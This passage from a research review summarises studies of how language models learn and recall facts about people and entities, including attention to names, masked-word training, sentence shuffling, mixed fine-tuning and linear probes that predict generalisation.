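In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) offer a partial explanation. They trained small transformers on similar biographies, with new wording and order each time, and tested the models on wordings they hadn't seen for that person. The models first learned which answers are common overall, then went through a long plateau before they learned facts about individuals.

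During the plateau, the models' attention shifted toward the tokens of the name. When Zucchet and colleagues made a new model use a trained model's attention patterns, the plateau disappeared. They argue that until a model attends to the name, training it to predict an employer mostly changes how it processes the wrong tokens. Seeing some people frequently helps the model learn to attend to names sooner, and it can then attend to everyone else's names too.

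Their experiments also confirm that varied text matters. Random sentence order was crucial for learning, and the models needed at least some variety in wording.

### A model that reads in both directions

BERT-like models can have the same problem, even though they should depend less on the order of the sentences. Allen-Zhu and Li changed their GPT-2 into such a model and trained it to fill in hidden words, choosing 15 percent of the words at a time. It learned to answer questions about birth dates and majors but mostly failed on the other attributes, even with reworded and shuffled biographies. Query-based probing showed the same pattern.

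Their explanation is that the model predicts a hidden word from the most closely related visible word. If "WA" is hidden in "Bellevue, WA", the word "Bellevue" is a better clue than the person's name. Many majors are single words, and the day, month and year of birth don't predict one another, so the model has to predict these from the name.

Two-way attention can't be the whole reason, since LLaDA also has it and recalls facts at the name. The failure to do this seems to come from training a model to fill small gaps in otherwise complete text.

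### Does this happen in pretrained models?

The invented biographies are much more uniform than real text, and these models learned nothing else. A pretrained model already has a way of recalling facts about people, which it might also use for new facts.

In *Where is the answer?*, Saito, Sohn and colleagues (2024) found that pretraining doesn't remove the problem. They taught Llama-2 nine facts about each of 3,000 invented people, always in the same order. It answered questions about the first sentence well but did poorly on later sentences. It had the same difficulty with Wikipedia articles about new films. Shuffling the sentences helped, as did replacing some input tokens with random ones, which makes it harder for the model to rely on the exact preceding words.

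These models saw biographies and questions mixed together during training. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, this mixing raised accuracy to 86.6 percent even when each person had only one fixed biography, so its benefit must depend on the setup.

Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (*Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, 2025) examined that benefit in pretrained Llama, Pythia and Qwen models with about 3 to 4 billion parameters. They taught each model the biographies of 10,000 invented people, either before the questions or mixed with them. Mixed training raised accuracy on questions about new people by more than 38 points, although the models stored the biographies equally well under both kinds of training.

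They then trained linear classifiers to predict an attribute from the final layer after the model had read different parts of a biography. For a person's job, they compared the full preceding text with just the name and the words that introduce the job, such as "was involved in work as". In Llama, the shorter text reached 81.6 percent of the full text's accuracy after mixed training but only 47.8 percent after two-stage training. The models trained in two stages depended more on the rest of the biography, as expected from the earlier experiments.

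The name alone did much worse than the name plus the words for the relation, whereas the name was enough in query-based probing of well-trained small models. This suggests that the pretrained models retrieve a newly learned fact partly after the name, once the text has specified which fact is needed. Zhang and colleagues studied only facts that the models learned during fine-tuning, so their result may not apply to facts from pretraining.

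Other studies support the idea that varied text matters, but they don't show where the model stores the facts. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) reports that when a GPT-2 model was trained from scratch on films and their directors, its accuracy on questions about new films rose with the number of phrasings per fact. In *Facts in Stats* (Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis, 2025), tiny transformers needed more training to learn facts that appeared in many contexts, but they could then recall those facts in new contexts. With very little variety, some never learned to do this, however long they were trained.

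### Readability and later learning

When Allen-Zhu and Li changed the training text, both the probe's accuracy and the model's accuracy on questions changed. This shows that varied text matters, but it doesn't show that the model can answer questions because the fact is attached to the name. Some other change in the model could cause both the attachment and the correct answers.

The best evidence on facts from ordinary pretraining comes from Mehri and Schütze's *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026). They assigned each continent an arbitrary animal and trained models to answer "crab" for Paris, without explaining why. A model that then answers "crab" for Munich must be using information it had already stored about the two cities. They repeated this with 70 relations and eleven models of 2 to 27 billion parameters.

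The probe score is how well a linear probe can read the original fact, such as the continent, at the last subject token before fine-tuning. Within each model, this score correlated with accuracy on new names at 0.87 to 0.92, while the model's ability to state the original fact correlated at 0.63 to 0.74. The probe score's correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for that ability, the number of answers and names, and how often the names occur in pretraining text. So a model may be able to state a fact and still have trouble building on it.

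The models' mistakes also resembled the probe's. When a model chose the wrong animal, Mehri and Schütze converted it back to the corresponding continent. The probe's top three guesses included that continent in 21.5 percent of the errors, compared with 8.8 percent when they shuffled the wrong answers. The original model's top three answers included it in 11.5 percent, compared with 7.3 percent after shuffling.

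We should expect some correlation, because the probe and the fine-tuned model both have to sort names into groups after seeing labeled examples, which is easier when the relation has clearly separated groups. A stronger test would be to take a model trained on varied biographies, remove the employer from the hidden states at the name, and see whether the model can still answer the question.
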